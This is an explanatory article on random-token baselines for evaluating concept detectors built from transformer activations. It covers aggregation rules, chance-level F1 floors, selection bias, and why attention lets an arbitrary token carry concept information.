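# Random-token baselines in evaluating concept detectors

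## What are a concept detector and a random-token baseline?

A concept detector is a procedure that uses a machine-learning model's internal activations to decide whether an input contains a particular concept, such as a dog in a photograph or sarcasm in a post. Interpretability researchers, who study how models represent what they process, use these detectors to link the numbers inside a model to ideas that people recognise. These models split each input into small units called tokens and compute separate numbers for each token, so a detector needs a way to reach one verdict from many numbers. A random-token baseline is a very crude way to do this. It picks one token at random and applies the detector's usual arithmetic to that token alone. Evaluators compare more careful methods with this baseline, and several standard methods have only matched it or done worse.

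### From tokens to vectors

The models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building large language models. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens. In text a token is a word or a piece of a word; in an image it is a small patch. The model represents each token by a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to every vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for token i at layer l as

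hᵢ(l) = hᵢ(l−1) + aᵢ(l) + fᵢ(l)

Here aᵢ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and fᵢ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A 400-token passage in a 32-layer model yields 400 vectors at each layer, or 12,800 in all. A detector usually uses the vectors from a single layer.

Some transformers add an extra vector to each input, at a special position labeled [CLS] (for "classification"). This vector doesn't correspond to any particular word or patch and serves as a summary of the whole input.

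### Concept vectors and activation scores

A concept vector is a direction in the space of these activations that is meant to represent one human-understandable concept. The classic method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An analyst interested in stripes collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, records the model's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's decision boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line on a page, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that the vector varies somewhat with the random examples the analyst samples and with chance in the training.

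Some concept detectors need no classifier, so they take less compute to build. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of how concept signals spread over tokens, uses detectors both with and without a classifier. Its "mean prototype" is the average vector of the positive examples. Its "linear separator" is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary of a linear model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

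The mean difference, μ₁ − μ₀, is closely related to the prototype. Here μ₁ is the average vector of the examples with the concept, and μ₀ is the average of those without it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the mean difference ignores how widely the examples within a class scatter. If they scatter most along the line joining the two averages, the classes overlap along that line. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this by using the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance. This direction gives the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

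Whichever way the analyst obtained the vector v, the next step is the same. The activation score of a token with vector z is the dot product

s = z · v

that is, the sum of the products of matching entries. A large positive score means that the token's vector points along the concept direction; a negative one means that it points away. For a linear separator the score corresponds to the signed distance from the decision boundary, and for a mean prototype, with normalised vectors, to cosine similarity.

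### Aggregation rules

An input with n tokens now has n scores, s₁ to sₙ. An aggregation rule, also known as a pooling rule, turns them into one score S for the whole input. Goldberg and colleagues define these:

- maximum: S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)
- mean: S = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- last token: S = sₙ
- [CLS] token: S = z_CLS · v_CLS
- random token: S = sⱼ, with j drawn uniformly from {1, …, n}

The maximum suits a concept that occupies a small part of the input, such as one dog in a wide landscape, but a single stray token can cause a false detection. The mean weights all tokens equally, so it dilutes a signal that only a few of them carry. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes this trade-off. The last token suits language models that read from left to right, because only the final position has access to the entire text.

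The [CLS] rule uses a separate concept vector, v_CLS, because summary vectors and token vectors occupy different regions of the space. The text models in the SuperActivator study have no [CLS] token, so Goldberg and colleagues use the average of the token vectors instead. Because the dot product is linear, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean token vector. For text, the mean rule and the [CLS] rule therefore differ mainly in which concept vector they use.

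Averaging scores is also common outside this study. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the same formula for its simplest classifier. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also averages per-token scores, partly because they can be displayed as a heatmap over the text. It compares this method with attention pooling, in which training determines each token's weight. A random token, in contrast, is chosen without regard to the input.

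### Thresholds and metrics

The detector reports "present" when S reaches a threshold τ. Theory doesn't determine τ or the layer, so researchers choose both using validation data, which are labelled inputs kept separate from the fitting and test examples. Goldberg and colleagues try six to nine layers per model. For each concept and aggregation rule, they select the layer and threshold that perform best on the validation data, then fix both before scoring the test set. The random-token rule gets its own layer and threshold, chosen in the same way.

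"Best" here means the highest F1, a metric built from two others. Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs contain a dog. The prevalence of the concept, its share of the dataset, is then 0.2. A detector flags 25 photographs, and 15 of them do contain a dog. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are right, is 15/25 = 0.6. Its recall, the share of actual dogs that it found, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

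F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.9 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the smaller of the two, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. But F1 depends on prevalence, and even a detector that flags every input gets an F1 above zero. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that tuning for F1 produces exactly this detector when every input has the same detector score.

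The other common metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* found that AUROC stayed mostly flat as prevalence changed, apart from small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare.

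### A worked example

Take the concept "dog" and two five-token sentences, with one word per token. All the scores are invented.

| Sentence | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My dog chased a ball | −0.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Her cat chased a ball | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.8 for every rule, the detectors give these verdicts:

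| Rule | Dog sentence | Cat sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.4, present | 1.0, present (wrong) |
| Mean | 0.70, absent (wrong) | 0.16, absent |
| Last token | 0.3, absent (wrong) | 0.0, absent |
| [CLS] token | 1.1, present | 0.4, absent |
| Random token | present in 2 of 5 possible draws | present in 1 of 5 possible draws |

Most of these errors come from using the same threshold for every rule. The maximum of several scores is usually higher than their mean, so 0.8 is too lenient for the maximum and too strict for the mean. With thresholds of 1.5 for the maximum, 0.4 for the mean and 0.2 for the last token, all three rules classify both sentences correctly. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning each rule's threshold separately.

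Tuning the threshold cannot do the same for the random token. Its average score for the dog sentence is 0.70, the same as the mean rule's, but the result depends on a single draw, and no threshold separates the two sentences on every draw. The baseline still does better than chance. The dog sentence has the higher score in 17 of the 25 possible pairings of a token from each sentence, which gives an AUROC of 0.68 for this pair of sentences, even though the rule does not use the position of the word "dog".

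### Two designs under one name

In the design described so far, the concept vector is fixed before its scores are combined, and the aggregation rules differ only in how they combine them. The random-token baseline, which Goldberg and colleagues call RandTok in their tables, applies the same vector to one random token per input.

A second design reverses the order, first combining the token vectors themselves into one vector per passage and then training a new probe on the result. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal representations. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), a benchmark of 19 pooling rules for language models, uses this design with logistic regression probes. Its random rule, A3_random, represents a passage by the vector hₖ of one token, with k drawn uniformly from the passage's T positions. The probe for this rule is trained on randomly chosen token vectors and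 then classifies other randomly chosen token vectors. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses the second design with probes that predict whether a language model's answer is reliable. One of its baselines builds the probe's input from a randomly sampled token of the answer.

A fixed concept vector may fit a random token badly, for example because the analyst derived it from the tokens that show the concept most plainly. A probe trained on random tokens can learn to use whatever information is available at those positions, such as traces of a passage's general style. A good score for the trained probe therefore shows that a classifier can learn the concept from arbitrary positions, while a good score for the fixed vector shows only that one particular direction already works there.

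In the first design, the maximum is the score of one actual token, while Agarwal's benchmark takes the largest value in each dimension separately, so the resulting vector may match no token in the passage. Agarwal also uses the same layer for every rule within a model, the one at which mean pooling works best, whereas in the SuperActivator study each rule has its own layer. Agarwal's benchmark reports AUROC on balanced classes, so its results are not directly comparable to F1 scores from datasets in which some concepts are rare.

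### What the control isolates

The F1 score of a maximum-based detector depends on the model's representations, the concept vector, the tuning of layer and threshold, the prevalence of the concept, and the rule for choosing a token. The score alone does not show how much the rule contributes. A random-token baseline changes only that rule, picking a token at random instead of the highest-scoring one. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector reaches an F1 of 0.80 and the baseline reaches 0.45 on the same data. The setup then achieves 0.45 without any deliberate choice of token, and choosing the highest-scoring token adds the other 0.35.

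The mean rule, like the random-token baseline, does not favor any position. Its advantage over the baseline comes from averaging all n scores instead of using one, which partly cancels out the noise in individual token scores. The last-token and [CLS] rules make the cleanest contrast with the baseline because each also uses just one vector per input and depends entirely on that position being a good one.

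The control uses the same concept vector, so it cannot show whether v represents "dog" or something that tends to accompany dogs, such as grass. Goldberg and colleagues call it a weak baseline but add that attention spreads information widely enough for a random token to keep meaningful cues. The 0.45 in the example may therefore reflect some real evidence about the concept as well as the score that pure guessing would get on the same dataset.

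## Is a random token really a chance-level control?

In a random-token baseline, only the token's position is random. The baseline still uses a trained model, a fitted concept vector, and a tuned layer and threshold. Its verdicts can therefore be closely related to the input, whereas those of a chance-level detector are unrelated to it.

With the threshold τ fixed, the probability that the baseline flags an input equals the share of that input's tokens that score τ or higher. If 50 of the 250 patches in a photograph reach the threshold, the baseline flags that photograph one time in five. Let r be the average share for inputs that contain the concept, and f the average share for inputs that don't. Then r is the baseline's expected recall and f is its expected false-positive rate. The baseline is at chance only if r and f are equal at every threshold, and a concept vector that works at all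 will tend to push r above f. (A start-of-text marker makes a better chance control, because in a left-to-right model nothing from the passage can reach it.)

### Two predictors that ignore the input

Two very simple predictors show what F1 a detector can get with no information about the input. Write TP for the share of the dataset that a detector flags correctly, FP for the share it flags wrongly, and FN for the share that contains the concept but goes unflagged. In these terms,

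F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The constant-positive predictor flags everything. If the concept has prevalence p, then TP = p, FP = 1 − p and FN = 0, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The coin-flip predictor flags a random share q of the inputs. It catches the same share of the positives as of the negatives, which gives TP = pq, FP = (1 − p)q and FN = p(1 − q). The denominator then simplifies to p + q, and

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

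The flagged inputs are a representative sample of the dataset, so precision equals the prevalence p and recall equals the flagging rate q. The F1 score is therefore the harmonic mean of p and q.

| Prevalence p | Constant-positive F1 | Fair-coin F1 (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

An F1 of 0.45 for a random token, as in the previous section's invented example, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the concept's prevalence. If the concept appears in 20% of the inputs, flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.33, and the random token scores 0.12 higher. If it appears in 29% of them, flagging every input gives 0.45, the same as the random token.

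AUROC doesn't have this problem, since both predictors get 0.5 at any prevalence.

### What tuning does to a useless score

The constant-positive predictor is the right floor for a detector with a threshold tuned for F1. The slope of the coin-flip formula with respect to q is 2p² / (p + q)², which is always positive, so flagging more inputs at random always raises the expected F1. The best rate is therefore q = 1, which flags every input. The proof in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* uses the same argument for a detector that gives every input the same score.

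A random token doesn't give every input the same score, even when it carries no information. Its score varies from draw to draw. A more general theorem in the same paper covers this case. It states that the detector with the best F1 flags an input with score s if and only if

p · P(s | present) / ((1 − p) · P(s | absent)) ≥ J

where P(s | present) is the probability (or density) of that score among inputs with the concept, and J = TP / (TP + FP + FN) for that best detector. For a useless score the two probabilities are equal and cancel, so the left side is p / (1 − p) whatever s is. Flagging everything gives J = p. Since p / (1 − p) is larger than p, every input passes the test.

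One dataset in the SuperActivator study seems to show this happening. For the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o write 1,446 short paragraphs, about half of them with exactly one sarcastic sentence. The constant-positive F1 is 0.658, and the random token gets 0.659 in 11 of the 12 combinations of three language models and four kinds of concept vector. The scores would hardly match to three decimal places across three models if the detectors were responding to the text. The mean rule also gets 0.659 in 11 of its 12 combinations, so most of its ties with the random token on this dataset are probably ties between two detectors that flag everything.

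An F1 at the floor does not prove that a score is useless, however. Take a concept with prevalence 0.2, and suppose that token scores come in only two sizes, high and low. In photographs with a dog, 20% of the patches score high; in the others, 5% do. A random token is then four times as likely to score high when there is a dog. But flagging only the high scores gives

F1 = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)f) = 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29

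which is less than the 0.33 for flagging everything. Tuning for F1 therefore settles on flagging everything and throws the information away. The AUROC of the same random token is 0.575, so the ranking still shows what the F1 score hides. The random token has trouble here because, unless it flags everything, its recall cannot exceed the share of patches that respond to the dog.

### CLEVR and iSarcasm

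The floor changes how to interpret the results on two of the paper's datasets. The first is CLEVR, a set of 1,000 synthetic images, each showing a single red, green or blue sphere, cylinder or cube. Each of the six concepts is present in about a third of the images, so the formula gives a floor of 0.50. Goldberg and colleagues report 0.502 for the constant-positive predictor and 0.414 for a random one, close to the 0.40 expected from a fair coin.

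In a later revision of the paper, the random token scores 0.488 on CLEVR with linear separators from the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which is no better than flagging every image. With the other seven combinations of model and vector type, it scores slightly lower, between 0.447 and 0.483.

A tuned detector can score a little below the floor because it is tuned and tested on different images. A threshold that leaves some inputs unflagged may do well on the validation images by luck, but on the test images it lowers recall without improving precision. A useless detector that flagged 91% of the test images would be expected to score 0.488.

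The second dataset, iSarcasm, pairs sarcastic tweets with sincere rewrites of the same message, and GPT-4o again added neutral text. Sarcasm is the only concept, and the pairing makes its prevalence about one half. The constant-positive F1 of 0.676 corresponds to a prevalence of 0.51. At that prevalence a fair coin should get an F1 of 0.505, and the reported random predictor gets 0.507.

With the same Llama model and linear separators, the random token scores 0.708 on iSarcasm in the revision. The appropriate baseline is 0.676, the score for flagging everything, because the threshold was free to settle there. The random token exceeds this baseline by 0.03, well within the 95% interval of ±0.054 around its score. Its 0.20 lead over the coin flip is therefore not clear evidence that an arbitrary token carries information about sarcasm. The other seven combinations score between 0.648 and 0.682,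 on both sides of the baseline. The revised results leave open whether the random token does better than chance on iSarcasm.

### How averaging over concepts moves the floor

CLEVR and iSarcasm are easy cases because all the concepts in each have about the same prevalence. Other datasets mix common and rare concepts, so the chance-level score depends on how the analyst averages across concepts. Goldberg and colleagues weight each concept's F1 by how often it occurs in the test set.

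Suppose that a dataset has two concepts, with prevalences of 0.5 and 0.05. Their constant-positive scores are 0.667 and 0.095. The plain mean is 0.38. The frequency-weighted mean is

(0.5 × 0.667 + 0.05 × 0.095) / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.61

The predictor is the same, but its average score is 0.23 higher. Applying the formula to the average prevalence, 0.275, gives 0.43, which matches neither mean. The only safe way to get the floor is to compute it for each concept and then average those values exactly as the detectors' scores are averaged.

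Plain averaging also distorts the overall score. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* points out that scores on common labels are always high, while scores on rare labels can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Differences between detectors on rare labels therefore dominate a plain mean. Weighting by frequency shifts the influence to common concepts, on which even a useless detector scores well.

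The table compares the random token with the paper's two uninformed predictors, all for Llama. The random-token scores use linear separators. COCO and Pascal contain photographs of everyday objects, OpenSurfaces has labels for materials such as wood and glass, and GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labeled by emotion. The uninformed predictors' scores come from the paper's first version.

| Dataset | Constant-positive | Coin flip | Random token (revision) | Random token (first version) |
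|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.502 | 0.414 | 0.488 | 0.967 |
| COCO | 0.316 | 0.262 | 0.412 | 0.606 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.341 | 0.282 | 0.380 | 0.438 |
| Pascal | 0.380 | 0.310 | 0.450 | 0.659 |
| Sarcasm | 0.658 | 0.519 | not used | 0.659 |
| iSarcasm | 0.676 | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.885 |
| GoEmotions | 0.102 | 0.095 | 0.187 | 0.372 |

In the revision, the random token clearly beats the floor on COCO, Pascal and GoEmotions, where its 95% interval does not overlap the constant-positive predictor's. On OpenSurfaces the intervals overlap slightly. Ranking the datasets by raw score alone would give a very different order. GoEmotions has the lowest random-token score in the revision, 0.187, but this is almost twice the floor, and it is better evidence than iSarcasm's 0.708 that an arbitrary token carries information.

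The two versions of the paper report very different scores for the random token. On CLEVR its F1 falls from 0.97 in the first version to 0.49, the floor, in the revision, and it also drops on the other five shared datasets. Both versions define the rule by the same formula. The first mentions choosing thresholds from a fixed grid of percentiles, while the revision tunes them continuously, but a finer choice of threshold could hardly cause so large a drop on CLEVR, so there is probably another cause. Anyone who quotes a random-token score from this study should say which version it comes from. The floors are more reliable because they depend only on the labels and the averaging.

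### The best of many tries

The floors so far apply when only one predictor is tested. In practice, an analyst tests several layers, vectors and settings and keeps the best. The best of many useless detectors will usually beat nominal chance on the data used to choose it, and the effect is largest when that dataset is small.

A researcher choosing a prompt for a language model may try hundreds on the same validation set and report the best one, usually next to the accuracy (the share of verdicts that are right) expected from a single random guesser. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers, and they calculate the accuracy expected from that best guesser.

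Suppose that each guesser answers n questions and gets each one right with probability g, which is 1/2 for a yes-or-no question. The number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k right. All t independent guessers get at most k right with probability F(k)ᵗ. Subtracting the probability that they all get at most k − 1 right leaves the probability that the best one gets exactly k. The expected accuracy of the best guesser is therefore

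E[best accuracy] = (1/n) × Σ k · [F(k)ᵗ − F(k−1)ᵗ]

with the sum running over k from 1 to n. For t = 1 this reduces to g, the usual chance level.

With 100 yes-or-no examples, the best of ten random guessers has an expected accuracy of 0.575 rather than 0.50. With 1,000 examples, it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach the same expected accuracy. A single guesser gets at least 60 of 100 right about 3% of the time, and the best of ten does so about 25% of the time, though many readers would take that score as a sign of real skill.

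To see how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno tested six language models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision, on 16 multiple-choice tasks. They ran 288 experiments, varying the worked examples in the prompt and trying up to 200 prompts per setting. The best prompt beat the usual chance level in 255 experiments, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not beat the best score expected from the same number of random guessers. These 56 cases were concentrated in a few tasks. A 100-example task that asks models to identify a film from emoji accounted for 11 of them.

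Concept detectors leave a lot of room for this kind of selection. Goldberg and colleagues try nine layers of Llama for images, close to the ten tries in the calculation above. The search is much wider for the concept vectors they get from k-means, which sorts token vectors into clusters without using labels. They form 1,000 clusters and match each concept to the cluster whose vector gives the best F1 on the validation data. With that many candidates, some will fit a small validation set by accident.

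The formula assumes independent guessers, so it does not carry over directly to such a search. Neighbouring layers of one model produce similar scores, so nine layers amount to fewer than nine independent tries, and setting t to the number of layers would make the baseline too strict. The formula also applies to accuracy, and F1 has no equally simple distribution. An analyst can avoid both problems by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure many times, from fitting the vector to choosing the layer and threshold. The resulting scores show what the procedure achieves when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. Yauney and Mimno discuss such permutation tests as an older alternative to their own method, which needs no retraining because the distribution of random accuracies is already known.

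The maximum-random baseline applies only to the best validation score. Accuracy on a separate test set doesn't need this correction, because the analyst did not use that set for selection. Yauney and Mimno found that, before testing, the maximum-random baseline is still useful because it predicts better than the usual one whether a prompt will beat chance on held-out data. Researchers can therefore avoid using the test set on prompts that are likely to fail.

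The SuperActivator scores come from a separate test set, so the search over layers and clusters does not inflate them. But a reader can reintroduce selection bias by picking the most striking result from a finished table. The random token's 0.708 on iSarcasm, from Llama with linear separators, is the highest of eight scores, so its 0.03 lead over the floor is weaker evidence than it would be if that combination had been the only one tested.

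## Why can a random token reveal a concept, and when should another choice beat it?

A random token can reveal a concept because attention copies information between tokens. For example, the token for a patch of grass can carry information about the dog standing on it. Also, some concepts, such as a formal register or an angry tone, show in most of the words of a text, so nearly any token is evidence of them. Whether another rule beats the random token depends on how many tokens carry the signal, how strongly they carry it, and how correlated their errors are.

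### How attention copies a concept

Attention updates each token by adding a weighted sum of information from other tokens. Goldberg and colleagues work out what this does to concept scores in an idealised case: an attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer) that responds only to the concept direction. The score of token i then changes from layer l to layer l + 1 as

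sᵢ(l+1) = sᵢ(l) + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ(l)

Here λ is the strength of the head, and αᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The shares add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ), where γ is a positive constant.

Suppose a photograph has ten patches, one of which shows a dog and scores 5, while the other nine score 0. Let λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. For a background patch, γ sᵢ sⱼ is 0 for every j, so it attends equally to all ten patches. Their average score is 0.5, so the background patch gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In a photograph where all ten patches score 0, the scores stay at 0. After one step, any patch of the first photograph therefore outscores any patch of the second. The dog patch gives about 94% of its attention to itself and rises from 5 to about 6.9, so the step also widens the gap between the dog patch and the background patches.

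Real heads also respond to other things, and many heads and feed-forward networks act on the same tokens, so the trace can be weak or lost in noise. Goldberg and colleagues estimate how tokens outside a concept usually score by using only inputs that don't contain the concept, because background tokens next to a dog may already have absorbed some of the dog concept.

In a left-to-right language model, the sum covers only token i and the tokens before it, so the earlier a concept appears in the text, the more tokens can contain information about it.

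### What a word's vector reveals about its neighbours

Klafka and Ettinger (2020) measured these traces directly in *Spying on your neighbors*. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained small neural network classifiers to answer a yes-or-no question about one word from the vector of another. For example, one classifier used the vector of "questioned" to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. Each question had 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences, and each word position had its own classifier.

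The classifiers might have needed only the identity of each word, not its context. To check this, Klafka and Ettinger ran the same classifiers on GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in any sentence. These classifiers performed at chance on every word except the one they were being asked about. If classifiers succeed on the other words with a contextual model's vectors, they must therefore be using information that the model moved between words.

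GPT, which reads left to right, showed the expected pattern. Classifiers performed at chance on its vectors before the subject noun, but recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from every later word, including the second "the". They identified the subject's animacy more accurately from GPT's vectors for the verb and object than from its vector for the subject itself. BERT, which reads in both directions, encoded number and animacy strongly on all five words, but accuracy on gender was near perfect on the subject noun and only about 75% elsewhere.

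These results give a rough idea of what a random token could achieve in such a sentence. For the subject's number in GPT, one position is at 50% and four are close to 100%, an average of about 90%. For a property of the object, which comes last, four positions are at 50%, so the average can't exceed 60%.

The words in these sentences are close together, which might explain why information spreads so well between them. Klafka and Ettinger tested this by lengthening the sentences with phrases such as "who was hungry" and "angry and competent", but the patterns for GPT and BERT stayed much the same. A harder test, picking the exact neighbouring word from 30 candidates, gave results well above chance but far from perfect. General properties of a word therefore spread more reliably than its identity. This helps a concept detector, since a concept is usually a general property.

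All these accuracies come from trained classifiers, so they better indicate how accurate a trained probe could be on a random token than how well a fixed concept vector would score.

A single token can also carry information about a longer passage, but how much varies widely by kind of token. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the whole preceding text from one token. They combined that token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the language model to regenerate the text from it. Across models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction of Wikipedia fragments worked best from determiners (words like "the") and punctuation marks, and nouns were among the worst. Function words and punctuation make up a large share of English text, so a random draw often picks one of them.

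Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such tokens from test questions. Removing stopwords and punctuation lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 0.430 to 0.351. When GPT-4o removed only the tokens it classified as safe to drop, accuracy was 0.403. This is weaker evidence than the reconstruction because the deletions also produce unusual, broken sentences.

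Models may also differ in how much they rely on these tokens. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, intervened on punctuation tokens and measured the effect on performance. In several layers of GPT-2, punctuation was necessary and sufficient to preserve performance. This was much less true of DeepSeek and not true of Gemma. A random token's score on one language model is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

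### Image patches that carry the whole image

The best-known evidence in images comes from *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), which found that about 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2-g had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers were mostly in plain areas such as uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours, and they held little information about their own pixels or position. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons that add very large values to those tokens.

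Darcet and colleagues tested what information the outliers contain by picking one random token per image, either an outlier or an ordinary patch, and training a linear classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. Accuracy on ImageNet was 65.8% from an ordinary patch, 69.0% from an outlier and 86.0% from the [CLS] token. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

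The main object in an ImageNet picture often fills much of the frame, so a random patch may well land on it, and the figure for ordinary patches doesn't prove that attention spread anything. Telling aircraft models apart is a more revealing task. Ordinary patches gave 17.1% on it, outliers 79.1% and [CLS] 87.3%. An outlier in empty sky can hardly identify an aircraft from its own pixels, so attention probably brought it information from elsewhere in the image.

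A random-token baseline rarely samples these outliers, though. Only 2.4% of tokens exceed Darcet and colleagues' cutoff, so a uniform draw would score about 19% on the aircraft task, even with separate classifiers for outliers and ordinary patches. The baseline's score therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary patches.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the ImageNet experiment on six models, counting the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors as outliers. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

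| Model | Random ordinary patch | Random outlier | [CLS] or average of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 80.9% |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 82.0% |

Ordinary patches do well in every model, including DINOv2-S, which has no distinct group of outliers. But the advantage of outliers over ordinary patches nearly vanishes in DINOv2-S and reverses in PVT-b2, a model that progressively merges patches into larger regions. The whole-image vector beats a random ordinary patch by 8 to 32 percentage points, so a single patch holds a lot of information about an image, but not all of it.

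A token may also score high because of something elsewhere in the input. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic (2026)* shows a learned feature for "Despair" that responds in several distant regions of an image at once, and attributes such patterns to the early mixing of information across a transformer's tokens.

### Concepts that are everywhere already

Some concepts leave evidence in most tokens, even before attention copies information between tokens. Bureaucratic prose, for example, shows in word choice, sentence structure and punctuation throughout a passage, whereas hedging may depend on a single "perhaps". In Agarwal's benchmark of trained probes, the AUROC averaged over all pooling rules and models is 0.94 for bureaucratic prose and 0.41, no better than chance, for hedging.

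These examples suggest two simple models of token scores, one in which every token carries the same signal and another in which only a few tokens carry it.

### A model in which every token carries the signal

Suppose the concept, when present, raises the score of every token in the input by m. Each score also contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and the noise in any two tokens of the same input has correlation ρ.

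Draw one random token from an input with the concept and one from an input without it. The difference between their scores has mean m and variance 2s². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC(random token) = Φ(m / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Averaging n tokens leaves the shift m unchanged but reduces the noise. The variance of the sum of n noise terms is ns² + n(n − 1)ρs², and dividing by n² gives

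variance of the mean = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The AUROC of the mean rule therefore has the same formula, with this variance in place of s². The table gives the results for m = s.

| Correlation ρ | Random token | Mean of 10 tokens | Mean of 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The mean score of 400 tokens is a nearly perfect detector if the noise is independent across tokens. But if the noise has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between tokens, all 400 together do barely better than one, because most of the noise is common to the whole input and averaging can't remove it. For instance, a text about pet food may raise the "dog" score of every token without mentioning a dog.

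If the random token and the mean nearly tie, and both are clearly above chance, the likely reason is that the tokens share most of their noise. The two also tie if m = 0, but at 0.50. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say (2026)* justifies pooling as a way to recover signal that no single position retains. In this model, pooling helps only to the extent that the tokens' errors differ.

The correlation has to extend across the whole input to have this effect. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, simulates token scores in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.3 that fades with distance. Averaging 400 such scores reduces the noise about as much as averaging 215 independent ones. If every pair had a correlation of 0.9, averaging 400 scores would reduce the noise only as much as 1.1 independent ones.

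The last token has the same distribution as any other in this model, so it ties with the random token at every ρ. The maximum falls between the random token and the mean. With 400 tokens and ρ = 0, its AUROC is about 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the random token. With ρ = 0.9, it drops to 0.77, and all four rules are practically tied.

### A model in which a few tokens carry the signal

Now suppose each input has 100 tokens. If the concept is present, 10 of them belong to it, and the other 90 look like tokens from any other input. Errors are independent between tokens. Half of the inputs contain the concept, so flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.67.

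Let the threshold catch 40% of concept tokens and 2% of others. These figures are close to a real case: on photographs labelled by material, Goldberg and colleagues found that, even at the best layer, only about 40% of concept tokens scored above the 98th percentile of other tokens. The maximum rule flags an input if at least one token passes, so for an input without the concept the chance of a false alarm is

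1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The rule finds nearly every input that has the concept, but it also flags 87% of those that don't, because each input has 100 tokens and the error rate is 2% per token. Its F1 is about 0.70, hardly better than flagging everything.

Suppose a stricter threshold flags 15% of concept tokens and 0.05% of others. False alarms fall to 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. The rule still finds 81% of the inputs with the concept, because only one of the ten concept tokens has to pass. F1 rises to about 0.87.

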